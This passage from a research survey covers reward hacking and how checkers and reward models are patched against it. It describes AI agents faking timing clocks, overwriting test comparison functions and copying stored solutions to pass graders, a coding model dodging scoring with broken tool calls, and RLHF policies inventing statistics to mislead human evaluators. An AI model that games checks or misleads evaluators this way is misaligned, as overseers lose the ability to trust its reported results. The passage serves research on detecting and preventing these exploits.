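Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a separate detector to recognise exploits and leave the reward model unchanged. A policy called the Hacker tries to get high scores from the reward model without the detector flagging its answers. The detector trains on the Hacker's latest answers and on a store of earlier ones it missed, which keeps it from forgetting old exploits. Keeping old comparisons serves a similar purpose when a reward model is retrained repeatedly.

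The detector doesn't read the answer's text or its final score. It reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the reward model computes the score. Its examples of good answers are ones that people preferred and that passed a check against the task's own measure of success. For its examples of exploits, the team scores each Hacker answer by

(1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the human-preferred one, as a multiple of the usual gap between preferred and rejected answers. C measures how closely the Hacker's answer and the preferred answer match in the direction they differ from the rejected one inside the reward model. An answer with a G of 3 and a C of 0.1 gets 2.7, which marks it as suspicious, while one with the same G and a C of 0.9 gets 0.3.

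When the detector is ready, the team freezes it and trains an ordinary policy. The policy's reward is the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the detector's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, so an answer the detector confidently flags as an exploit gets almost no reward.

The most relevant comparison uses the same Hacker in two ways. One version trains the detector as described. The other adds the Hacker's answers to the reward model's training data, retrains the reward model once and uses no detector. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The sycophancy test measures how often the policy drops a correct answer because the user disagrees, and the code-gaming test measures how often it cheats on visible unit tests instead of solving the problem.

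| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO with the original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with an averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO after Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| PPO after retraining on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
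| PPO with the detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining undid about 73% of the rise in sycophancy that ordinary PPO caused, and the detector undid about 93%. For code gaming, retraining undid 46% and the detector 73%. Retraining also lowered helpfulness by nearly 9 points, whereas the detector lowered it by less than one. The averaged ensemble did worst of the four defences on both exploits, which is consistent with its members having learned the same bias from the same data.

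Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to retraining being a one-time fix that the policy eventually gets around, while the detector acts throughout training. But the detector is also frozen during that training, so neither defence adapts to the policy. It may matter more that the detector was trained against a Hacker that kept changing its strategy, while the reward model was retrained only once, and that the detector can use the reward model's internal activations.

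A separate test supports that last explanation. The team collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores from the reward model. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, and the detector averaged 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's activations therefore contain information that distinguishes exploits from good answers, but that information barely affects its final score.

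The detector is a learned checker, so a policy could find answers that get past it. Beigi and colleagues argue that it should withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a Hacker trying to evade it. They also say their method may not catch failures that come from the preference data. In those cases the reward model represents an exploit much like a preferred answer, so C is high and the formula doesn't flag it.

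### Transfer between kinds of exploit

Beigi and colleagues trained detectors on one kind of exploit, such as sycophancy, excessive length or code gaming, and tested them on the same kind and on others. They measured detection by the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.84 on the exploit they were trained on. They transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, scoring 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and code gaming was not much better than chance, at 0.55 to 0.62.

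The effect on trained policies followed the same pattern, though even weak detectors helped somewhat. A detector trained only on code gaming cut code gaming from 61.3% to 19.6%, while detectors trained only on sycophancy or only on length cut it to 48.2% and 51.6%, respectively. A detector trained on all three exploits nearly matched the specialists, reducing code gaming to 21.4% and sycophancy to 39.2%, compared with 19.6% and 38.4% for the specialists.

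Adversarial search protects reasonably well against exploits that resemble the ones it found, and against related ones such as flattery and padding. To protect against very different exploits, the developer must also search the tasks where those occur. This requires already knowing which tasks to search, which somewhat undercuts the promise of discovering unknown failures.

### Searching for under-rated answers

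Most adversarial methods look only for over-rated answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, also search for under-rated ones, which the ordinary loop rarely corrects.

Instead of using a labeller, they count answers from one policy as good and answers from another as bad. The first policy already follows the preferences in the data, and to find under-rated answers they steer it towards those that the reward model scores low. The second was trained on the same comparisons with the preferences reversed, and to find over-rated answers they steer it towards those that the reward model scores high. The method assumes that steering doesn't change whether a policy's answers are good or bad, and the team used a separate language model to test how often this held.

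Simple alternatives, such as random edits or prompting a language model to vary particular attributes, were about as good at finding over-rated answers but largely failed to find under-rated ones. Finding under-rated answers required guiding the search with the reward model's own scores.

The team searched for variants of only 5% of the training pairs, added the failures it found and retrained. On two safety datasets, the new reward model was on average less sensitive to four changes it hadn't trained on (extra length, repetition, misspelling and capitalisation), although it was slightly more sensitive to capitalisation. Its accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, it lost about three and nine pairs, which could be chance.

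Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the result is robust in general. They note that nobody can list all the ways of rewriting an answer, and that their search finds examples of failures without explaining them. Their method also can find only under-rated answers that the aligned policy can already write. In the five-answer example, it could find A if the aligned policy sometimes gives it, but not if A requires a skill that the policy lacks.

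### What "no attack found" means

Exploits may remain after an adversary stops finding them. The empty search shows only that one attacker, with one search budget, found no answer that the reward model overrates according to one judge. In counterexample-guided synthesis, an empty search can prove that no counterexample exists up to a stated bound, because the checker covers every input within it. An adversarial policy samples a tiny part of all possible answers and doesn't cover every answer up to any bound, so its empty search is not a proof.

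Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show how much robustness depends on the attacker. They tested reward models and two kinds of search model, which rank documents by relevance to a query. They attacked these models by editing a bad text until it outscored a good one, or by inserting an irrelevant sentence to raise a text's score. They trained models against each kind of attack separately, then tested them on the others.

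Training a 3-billion-parameter reward model against crude spelling and word-order changes cut that attack's success rate from 93.3% to 67.0%. The success rate of an attack that substitutes plausible words fell only from 99.3% to 96.0%. Training against inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 2.33% to 0.03%, but word substitution still succeeded 97.7% of the time. A model trained against several attacks at once was the most robust overall. Word substitution still succeeded on it 97.0% of the time, but took an average of 83 edits instead of 49.

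Training against one attack sometimes made another easier. In the reranker, one of the two kinds of search model, stronger training against inserted sentences was associated with weaker resistance to small edits. Larger reward models weren't reliably safer. In one public family, the crude edits succeeded in 86% of cases for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% for the 3-billion one and 84% for the 8-billion one.

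These attackers edit existing text, while a policy in training writes its own, so their success rates don't predict how often a policy will exploit a reward model. The combined training helped modestly in RLHF. A language-model judge preferred the policy trained on the hardened 8-billion-parameter reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary version in 42.6%; the rest were ties.

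The attacker's search budget can matter just as much. Tamber and colleagues hardened a retriever, a model that searches a large collection of documents, against small edits. A limited search then succeeded against it only 9.28% of the time, compared with 72.16% for the original. With 16 times as many candidates, the search succeeded 78.01% of the time against the hardened model and 99.66% against the original. Hardening did make the attacker work harder, but the first test made the model look nearly safe. Tamber and colleagues tested a retriever rather than a reward model, but the argument is not specific to retrieval.

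Small tests can miss exploits that appear many times in training. Suppose an attacker produces an exploit once in 1,000 attempts. A test with 128 attempts will find no exploits 88% of the time. A training run that samples 100,000 answers from a similar distribution would contain about 100 such exploits, and reinforcement learning would make each of them more likely.

The choice of judge matters because an attack that fools the judge is recorded as a failure. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the 70-billion-parameter public reward model, human annotators rated 83% of the attacks successful. The rate was 71% with the language model DeepSeek-R1 as judge and only 24% with another, Llama 405B. The team warns that language-model judges may underestimate the attack's success because the adversary's answers can fool them too. The judges agreed closely on the other two reward models, so a developer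 can't assume that a given judge is always too lenient.

This affects the finding that the attack stops working after two rounds. DeepSeek-R1 was the judge in the experiment on real preference data, and if it missed some exploits that a person would catch, the true success rate after two rounds may have been higher than it appeared. The human evaluation covered only the original reward models and 50 pairs for each method, and Bukharin and colleagues don't report a similar check after the repair.

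The adversary's objective can also end the search too early. Each round trains r₁ to lower its score for answers that r₂ scores low, so the adversary finds fewer exploits as the two models' scores move closer on the answers it can reach, whether or not the labeller would agree with either model. A stand-in with different pretraining could restart the search. In the three-model example, a fourth model that scored D at 1 would make D the adversary's first choice.

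Bukharin and colleagues also tested the repaired reward model with a second attacker, by training ordinary policies on it. Those policies improved for two to three times as many steps as before, although the adversary had found nothing more to exploit after two rounds. Before relying on a search that finds no exploits, a developer could run the same kind of test with other attackers, raise the budget until the success rate stops changing, and have people judge a sample of the attacks that the usual judge counted as failures.

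## How far a patch reaches beyond the exploit that prompted it

A patch starts from one exploit, but it can block more than that. KernelBench, a benchmark in which AI agents write fast programs for graphics processors, gives a simple example. Its checker is a program that compares the submission's output with a reference and measures its speed with an ordinary Python clock. An agent's code can replace that clock with one that always returns zero, and the checker then reports an infinite speedup. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, use this exploit to explain what a repair could look like. A developer who finds it could patch any of these:

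- The answer. The checker rejects this submission and copies of it.
- The mechanism. The checker tests whether the clock is genuine, which stops every submission with a fake clock.
- The family. The checker measures the time in a separate process that the submission can't modify, which stops fake clocks and other ways of interfering with the measurement.

A developer who patches a program chooses how far the patch reaches, but nobody directly chooses this when retraining a reward model. Retraining on a padded answer with a low label lowers that answer's score. How the network generalises determines whether other padded answers also lose points, and whether long answers that needed their length do too.

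### The union-of-exploits argument

A sceptic can argue that the loop never teaches the checker anything general:

1. New labels arrive only for answers that the policy has written.
2. Retraining changes the scores of those answers and of very similar ones, and leaves the rest alone.
3. Once the known exploits score low, the policy moves to an exploit that still scores high.

If all three premises hold, each round teaches the checker to reject one more exploit and its near copies. After 20 rounds it rejects 20 small groups of answers, and if thousands of exploits exist, the policy can still use many others. The five-answer lookup table satisfies the first two premises exactly, because a label there changes only one entry. Wang and colleagues go further in their survey. As part of a hypothesis about why reward hacking occurs, they suggest that policies and checkers that adapt to each other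 often stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them.

The first premise holds for the ordinary loop, but adversarial search weakens it. Zhong and colleagues search with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass the checker without doing the task, a fixer patches the checker, and a solver confirms that an honest solution still passes. The researchers also let the hacker read the checker's code. On one KernelBench task, hackers with this access twice found a way to slow down the reference program so that their own looked fast, which a stronger model without access never did in 49 attempts. Labels still cover only what some searcher has explored, so a weaker form of the premise holds.

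Zhong and colleagues tested the second premise, an empirical claim about generalisation, fairly directly. They collected 15 exploit strategies for KernelBench from other teams' public reports and kept them out of the patching loop. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then used these strategies in 133 attacks on one task's checker. Before patching, 62% of the attacks succeeded, and after eight rounds none did, so the patches blocked exploits that hadn't prompted them. But on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the success rate of documented exploits fell only from 50% to 39%.

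The difference probably comes from how the two benchmarks are graded. KernelBench uses the same checker for every task, so a patch made for one task applies to all of them. The final checker for the tested task contains patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal Bench tasks mostly have their own tests.

How far the patches reached also depended on which model had attacked. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the hacker, Gemini 3 Flash, couldn't read the checker's code, and the tasks didn't share patches. The loop stopped after two rounds because Gemini 3 Flash found nothing more. Attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised for itself then succeeded 20% of the time, down from 76%. Claude Opus 4.7, from a different developer, succeeded 61% of the time both before and after, so these patches covered what the Gemini models tend to try.

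The evidence on the second premise is mixed for learned checkers. The results of Wolf and colleagues' four rounds of retraining count against it, but Beigi and colleagues' detectors transferred poorly from flattery to cheating on code, which supports it.

The third premise holds only if some exploit scores higher than the good answers and the policy sometimes writes it. Run 2 of the five-answer example stopped on B after three exploits, and the policy would have stayed on B no matter how many more exploits there were with scores below 7.

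### A counting argument for the opposite case

Learning theory offers a simple argument that a checker can learn a great deal from each mistake. Suppose the labeller accepts or rejects answers by a fixed rule, and the developer has a list of 1,024 candidate rules that includes it. The halving method works like this:

1. For each new answer, every candidate on the list votes to accept or reject, and the checker follows the majority.
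2. The labeller reveals the correct decision.
3. The developer deletes every candidate that voted wrongly.

Each time the checker makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining candidates voted wrongly and are removed from the list. The labeller's own rule never votes wrongly, so it stays on the list. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 candidates to 1, so the checker makes at most 10 mistakes. This holds for any number of answers in any order, even if a policy picks each answer to fool the checker.

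Suppose an answer can have any of ten features, such as padding, flattery, headings and jokes, and the labeller rejects any answer with a feature they object to. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of objectionable features, and each is a candidate rule. The policy then writes an answer whose only listed feature is padding. Half of these rules reject it, so one label eliminates half of the candidates and settles whether padding is objectionable on every topic. The patch covers all padding because the candidates differ only in which features they reject.

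The union-of-exploits argument is the same calculation with a much longer list of candidate rules. A lookup table over a million answers can hold any pattern of accepting and rejecting, so it has 2^1,000,000 candidate rules, and the limit is a million mistakes, one per answer. A neural reward model lies between these cases. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^16,000,000,000 settings, so the limit is 16 billion mistakes, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Real networks generalise much better than that, but a developer can't work out how much better by counting settings.

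### When the rule is missing or the labels are one-sided

The limit of 10 depends on the labeller's rule being on the list of candidate rules. Suppose the labeller doesn't mind padding but rejects invented sources, which none of the ten features captures. The policy writes a padded answer with an invented source, and the labeller rejects it. The features capture only the padding, so the method deletes every candidate that allows padding. After this patch, the checker wrongly rejects good padded answers. When the labeller later accepts one of those, the method deletes all the remaining candidates.

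A gentler version halves a candidate's voting weight for each wrong vote instead of deleting it. At every mistake by the checker, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so at least a quarter of the total disappears. The best candidate, if it makes m mistakes, keeps a weight of (1/2)^m. Comparing the two gives

checker's mistakes ≤ 2.41 × (log₂ N + m)

where N is the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates and a best candidate that is wrong on 100 of 10,000 answers, the limit is about 265. The number of mistakes can keep growing for as long as the best candidate keeps making them.

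An error rate of 1% might be realistic for ordinary answers, but training moves the policy towards answers that the checker overrates. If no candidate checker can recognise invented sources, the policy could eventually put them in every answer, and m would then grow with each answer. The developer would then need better candidates, such as a checker that can look up sources.

One-sided labels cause a different failure. Suppose the labeller's rule is on the list, but labels arrive only for answers that the checker accepts, because the policy stops writing the others. The checker still accepts at most 10 exploits, because each bad answer it accepts gets a label that at least halves the list. But this limit no longer applies to good answers that the checker rejects. With the full list, three quarters of the candidates object to an answer that contains both headings and a joke, so the checker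 rejects it. If the labeller minds neither feature, the checker can go on rejecting these good answers indefinitely, as in the apple tasting problem.

### A growing list of prohibitions

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran a patching loop for 100 rounds. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of which imitate real regulations that had documented loopholes and were later amended. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads the rules and the scoring rubric and writes a plan. A second language model translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and gives a score.

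After each round, the system turns every successful loophole into a written patch that forbids it and adds the patch to a list. The policy sees the whole list in the next round, and a plan that violates any patch earns nothing. The main experiments ran for 10 rounds. Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100:

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
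| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues describe the scores as peaking early while the count of loopholes kept rising through all 100 rounds. "Early" fits three of the five cases well, but the procurement score peaked halfway through the run and the salary-cap score after about a third of it.

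Many of the later plans scored poorly but kept the mechanism of an earlier loophole and followed the wording of the patches more closely. The team explains that many patches targeted a loophole's visible form and left its mechanism working. In the terms used above, these patches reached the answer and sometimes a few paraphrases of it. The count of loopholes may therefore overstate the number of separate mechanisms, since the same mechanism might be counted again when it is reworded.

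The patches had an effect. In the last round, the pass rate was 0% in four of the five cases and 17% in the fifth, which suggests that few plans of any kind were getting past the list by then.

Training kept the search going. Across the 32 historical sets of rules, the trained policy rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators later closed. The same model rediscovered 43% when it was given the same kind of growing list in its prompt but no training. Multiplying the rubric's penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole, but the policy still found most of the loopholes. These results support the third premise of the union-of-exploits argument, at least in this setting.

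However, SocioHack tests lists of rules, not retrained reward models. Its scorer stayed frozen, so a loophole's outcome scored as high in round 100 as in round 1, and the patches only added prohibitions. Liu and colleagues conclude that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function. Retraining a reward model changes the reward, and it may also lower the scores of plans that nobody has forbidden.

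The reward formula also favoured continued searching. A plan that complied with the list received 1 point if it beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it didn't, plus up to 1 point for its rank among the plans sampled with it. A loophole with a poor outcome could still earn a good reward if the other plans in its group were worse. In ordinary training against a reward model, by contrast, a weak exploit has to compete with good answers on score.

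### One check that stopped an exploit

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) at Meta had much less trouble with their checker. *Gaia2* describes a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated smartphone apps. The checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a correct sequence of actions written by people. It requires an exact match for details like the recipient's ID and uses a language model to judge free text.

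When the team used this checker as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent found an exploit in search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. It filled the message with increasingly complex strings of code that said nothing useful, and the language-model judge accepted them. The team added one check on the style of the message, the same for every task. The team reports that this prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

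This account is short and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about how long the repair would last under heavier training. Still, there are plausible reasons why one check could work where 54 prohibitions on airline tickets failed. Every version of the exploit needed a message full of code, which a good reply to a question about someone's calendar never needs, so a single property separated them all from honest answers. The agent also had few other places to cheat, because the checker matched most other details exactly. By contrast, a plan that exploits a loophole in a ticket contract can look much like a legitimate plan, so a prohibition has to describe the loophole itself.

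Froger and colleagues also found that the checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 agent runs. The runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, not from a policy trained against the checker, so the figure provides little evidence about exploits. The team also tested the checker by altering correct sequences in known ways, and notes that such tests catch only behaviours that somebody anticipated.

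### Two repairs at Cursor

In *real time rl for composer*, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes repairing the rewards for its coding model, Composer. The model could avoid a negative reward on tasks it was likely to fail by making a broken tool call, a malformed request to run one of the editor's functions. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

Cursor describes a subtler exploit of the same sort in editing. The reward depended partly on Composer's edits, and at one point the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function again.

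Whichever exploit came first, both work because a response that escapes scoring is safer for the model than a bad attempt. Counting broken tool calls as failures still lets the model escape scoring by asking questions. A patch for all such exploits would have to give every response a suitable score, including responses that attempt nothing. That is hard because Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so it can't simply penalise them.

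### Isolating the grader

The broadest reported patches limit what a submission can affect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading an agent's code changes in a separate environment, so that nothing else the agent altered in its own workspace affects the grader. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a similar measure to protect test files, along with narrower repairs. Agents in its early experiments had copied solutions from the project's version history and from other copies of the code, so the developers removed the version history, build files, installed copies and parallel source folders. Each removal blocks one source of solutions in every task, but agents could still copy a solution stored elsewhere.

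*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much isolating the grader achieves by itself and how much further repairs add. The researchers moved grading for 102 Terminal Bench tasks into a separate environment that receives only the agent's expected output files. They then ran a hacker-fixer loop for up to 15 rounds with GPT-5.6-Luna, a comparatively weak model. The table shows how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, cheated successfully in three kinds of attack, and how often its honest attempts passed.

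| Checker | Known exploits as hints | No hints | Access to the checker's code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 10.5% | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 7.2% | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 7.2% | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

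Isolation, a single patch that covered a family of exploits, cut the success rate of known exploits from 95.4% to 18.3% on its own. Without isolation, known exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time after 15 rounds of narrower repairs.

Isolation did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the checker's code, because that attacker can write output that satisfies weak tests without tampering with the grader. The repairs lowered this attacker's success rate at every measured stage, by 19 points over the first two rounds and 4 over the last five. It still succeeded 63.1% of the time, which is closer to what the sceptic would predict.

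In one task, the hacker kept looking for new exploits as the fixer repaired earlier ones. The checker compared results using a function from a public library, and the hacker replaced that function with one that never reports a mismatch. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but the hacker found a way to overwrite that too, so the fixer put the comparisons directly into the test code. The hacker then tried made-up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and early exits, and the fixer repaired each weakness.

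Zeng and colleagues compared repair in rounds with collecting up to 15 successful attacks on the unrepaired checker and fixing them all at once. With safeguards for valid solutions in place, Claude Opus 5 had an 83.3% success rate against the checker repaired once when it could read the code. In the task just described, it won all three attempts against that checker and none against the one repaired in rounds. The hacker's tendency to move to whatever weakness remained therefore helped the fixer find weaknesses that the earlier attacks hadn't needed, although the sceptic counts that tendency against the loop.

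In these experiments, the checkers were programs and the attackers were instructed to cheat. Zeng and colleagues leave training a policy against the repaired checkers to future work.

### How many exploits remain and what they pay

The number of remaining exploits is of little use for predicting the policy's behaviour without their scores. Under the KL-penalty formula given earlier, π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), an exploit's share of the policy's outputs depends on its starting probability and its score.

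Suppose good answers make up 10% of what the starting policy writes and score 7, and β is 0.5. The other answers score too low to matter. Now compare two checkers:

- One leaves 1,000 exploits that score 6 and together make up 0.1% of the starting policy's answers. The trained policy writes one of them for about every 740 good answers.
- The other leaves a single exploit that scores 14, and the starting policy writes it once in a million attempts. The best policy writes it 12 times for every good answer.

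The second checker is much worse if training runs long enough for the policy to find the exploit, even though it looks a thousand times better by count. A rough test for a patch is therefore whether the highest-scoring exploit the policy can reach still outscores good answers by enough to make up for its rarity.

In SocioHack, the airline-ticket policy reached its highest score at the very start of training, and the loopholes it found later scored no higher. Its 65 loopholes show that the list of patches was incomplete, but not that cheating continued to earn as much reward as before. Zhong and colleagues' 0% on KernelBench also excludes smaller gains. They counted an attack as successful only if the checker reported a speedup of at least 12 times, partly because a few submissions at 10 to 12 times were arguably legitimate.

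How easily a policy can reach an exploit also matters. In Zeng and colleagues' final test, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts when it could read the checker's code, and in 12.1% without the code or hints. A policy in training usually can't read its checker, so its first attempts would probably succeed at a rate closer to the lower figure. Over many rounds of reward, though, it could learn some of what it would have learned from the code.

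### Patches that reject good answers

A patch can also reach too far and reject answers that the labeller would approve. Zhong and colleagues saw an extreme case on KernelBench. To save computing time, they replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution and counted a patch as safe if the reference still passed. Most honest solutions need PyTorch's standard method of loading custom graphics code, but the reference didn't use it. Several patches blocked that method along with the exploits, and nobody noticed during the run. After round 8, the checker stopped every attack but rejected every honest solution from the two stronger models.

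The round-5 checker had a 0% attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but much of this apparent security came from rejecting nearly everything. When Zhong and colleagues later had the fixer relax the excessive patches, the checker accepted 98% of the model's honest solutions, and 61% of that model's attacks succeeded. The round-8 checker kept its 0% attack success rate after the same treatment, so by then the patches could separate exploits from honest work.

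On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%, even with a language model acting as solver. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared intermediate results with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking success, but it also rejected solvers that had legitimately changed the method.

Patches written by language models can be too broad from the start. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write new tests to block known exploits in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real projects. Of these tests, 61.9% rejected the project's official fix. A second language model judged whether each test worked. Running the code could check 61 of the tests it approved, and it was wrong about 30 of them. It reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only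 one was.

Rajan kept only tests that accepted the official fix and rejected the exploit, which left working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one agent's training data. This check shows that a patch rejects one exploit and accepts one correct fix, but not that it would reject variants of the exploit or accept other correct fixes.

Zeng and colleagues used stricter safeguards. A reviewing model looked for changes to the task's requirements, the checker had to accept a stored set of known solutions, and a fresh agent had to solve the task without help. Without these safeguards, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed at the end, against 91.2% with them. Attacks with access to the code also succeeded somewhat less often without the safeguards, 57.5% against 63.1%, so part of the apparent extra security again came from the checker being stricter overall. In one task, a proposed repair accepted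 all 11 stored solutions and failed only when the fresh agent solved the task in a new way that needed a file the repair had excluded.

Retrained reward models have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Bukharin and colleagues' policies got worse when the reward model was trained on too many adversarial examples, and a network can learn to penalise a harmless feature that the exploits happen to share. A developer who retrains on padded answers could check for this by scoring a fixed set of good long answers before and after. The usual retraining loop won't catch the problem, since it rarely corrects under-rated answers.

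## When the labels do not match the designer's intent

Every patch described so far depends on a judgement that some answer is bad. In run 1 of the five-answer example, the labeller gave a score of 8 to E, a polished answer with invented sources. The loop settled on E, and each further label repeated the mistake.

Now suppose the labeller gives E a 10 and two designers use this labeller. The first wants filler text for a page layout and doesn't care whether the sources exist, so this designer values E at 10. The second wants a research summary and values E at 0. They agree on the values of the other four answers. Each runs the loop from the same starting point with the same random numbers.

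1. In the first round, both loops train the same policy against the same reward model, so they produce the same answers.
2. The labeller gives those answers the same labels in both loops.
3. Both reward models retrain on the same labels and come out identical, so the next round also starts from the same point.

The two loops therefore match in every round and end on E, which is the best answer for the first designer and the worst for the second. More rounds, an ensemble or an adversarial search wouldn't make the loops differ if all the judgements came from this labeller. An exploration bonus would get all five answers labelled, but both loops would still end on E.

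The same reasoning covers any two intents that lead to the same label on every answer the loop collects, but it doesn't prove that the loop fails. If the labeller and the first designer both value E at 8, the exploration bonus leads the loop to A, which both designers like best. Their disagreement about E then doesn't affect the result. Disagreement matters when it is about the answers that end up with the highest labels.

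### What the training record reveals

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a formal version for a checker that accepts or rejects each answer. They assume the checker never changes and accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The training record contains all the prompts, answers and verdicts, and the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients.

The record is the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, because the checker gives the same verdicts in both cases. An alarm based on the record that goes off 90% of the time when some accepted answers are wrong would therefore also go off 90% of the time when all of them are correct. Knowing that some are wrong doesn't identify them either. For any accepted answer and any method of classifying it from the record, some set of true labels consistent with the record makes the method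 wrong at least half the time. So no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking correct ones.

Moya and colleagues prove this only for a fixed checker. But if the checker is retrained on labels that would be the same under both truths, the step-by-step argument about the two designers applies again, so the retrained checkers are identical.

The reward can rise as the answers get worse. If the checker accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, 42% of all answers are correct. If further training raises acceptance to 80% but half of those answers are wrong, only 40% are correct. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. With 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. With 30%, it improved and then declined, and with 50% it declined throughout. Training makes accepted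 answers more likely, so a policy tends to learn more from wrong answers when many of its accepted answers are already wrong.

### Labellers who approve wrong answers

The strongest evidence that training can produce models that fool people comes from an early experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a set of tests (34 on average).

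The team used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, it used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to reading questions and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, it had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

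The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge 250 questions per task. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know which policy had written an answer. The table compares their judgements before and after training. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

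| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance, and between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors than before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so the evaluators weren't trying less hard.

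The trained policies had become better at defending wrong answers. On the reading task, they invented statistics, picked out misleading quotations and argued more consistently for the wrong option. On the programming task, their code was harder to read, so the evaluators relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed in full. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of them but failed the evaluator's tests early.

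A policy trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. Wen and colleagues didn't retrain anything on the evaluators' judgements. If a developer had, about 700 of every 1,000 wrong answers like those in the second row would have been labelled correct, and the next reward model would have learned to score them highly.

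The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this failure, but not how common it is. The policies were small and are now old, the tasks were narrow, and all the evaluators worked to a short deadline.

### More time, tools and help

One reply to the indistinguishable-intents argument is to improve the labels, because two intents that lead to the same labels from a hurried labeller may lead to different labels from a careful one.

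Wen and colleagues' setup supports this reply. Three to five people without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so people can answer them reliably given enough time. Similarly, running more tests makes it easier to catch a wrong program. A program that is right on 80% of inputs passes three randomly chosen tests 51% of the time, but passes 34 only about once in 2,000 attempts. The evaluators' odds of catching an error were worse than this because they wrote simple tests instead of random ones, and the policy had learned to pass simple tests.

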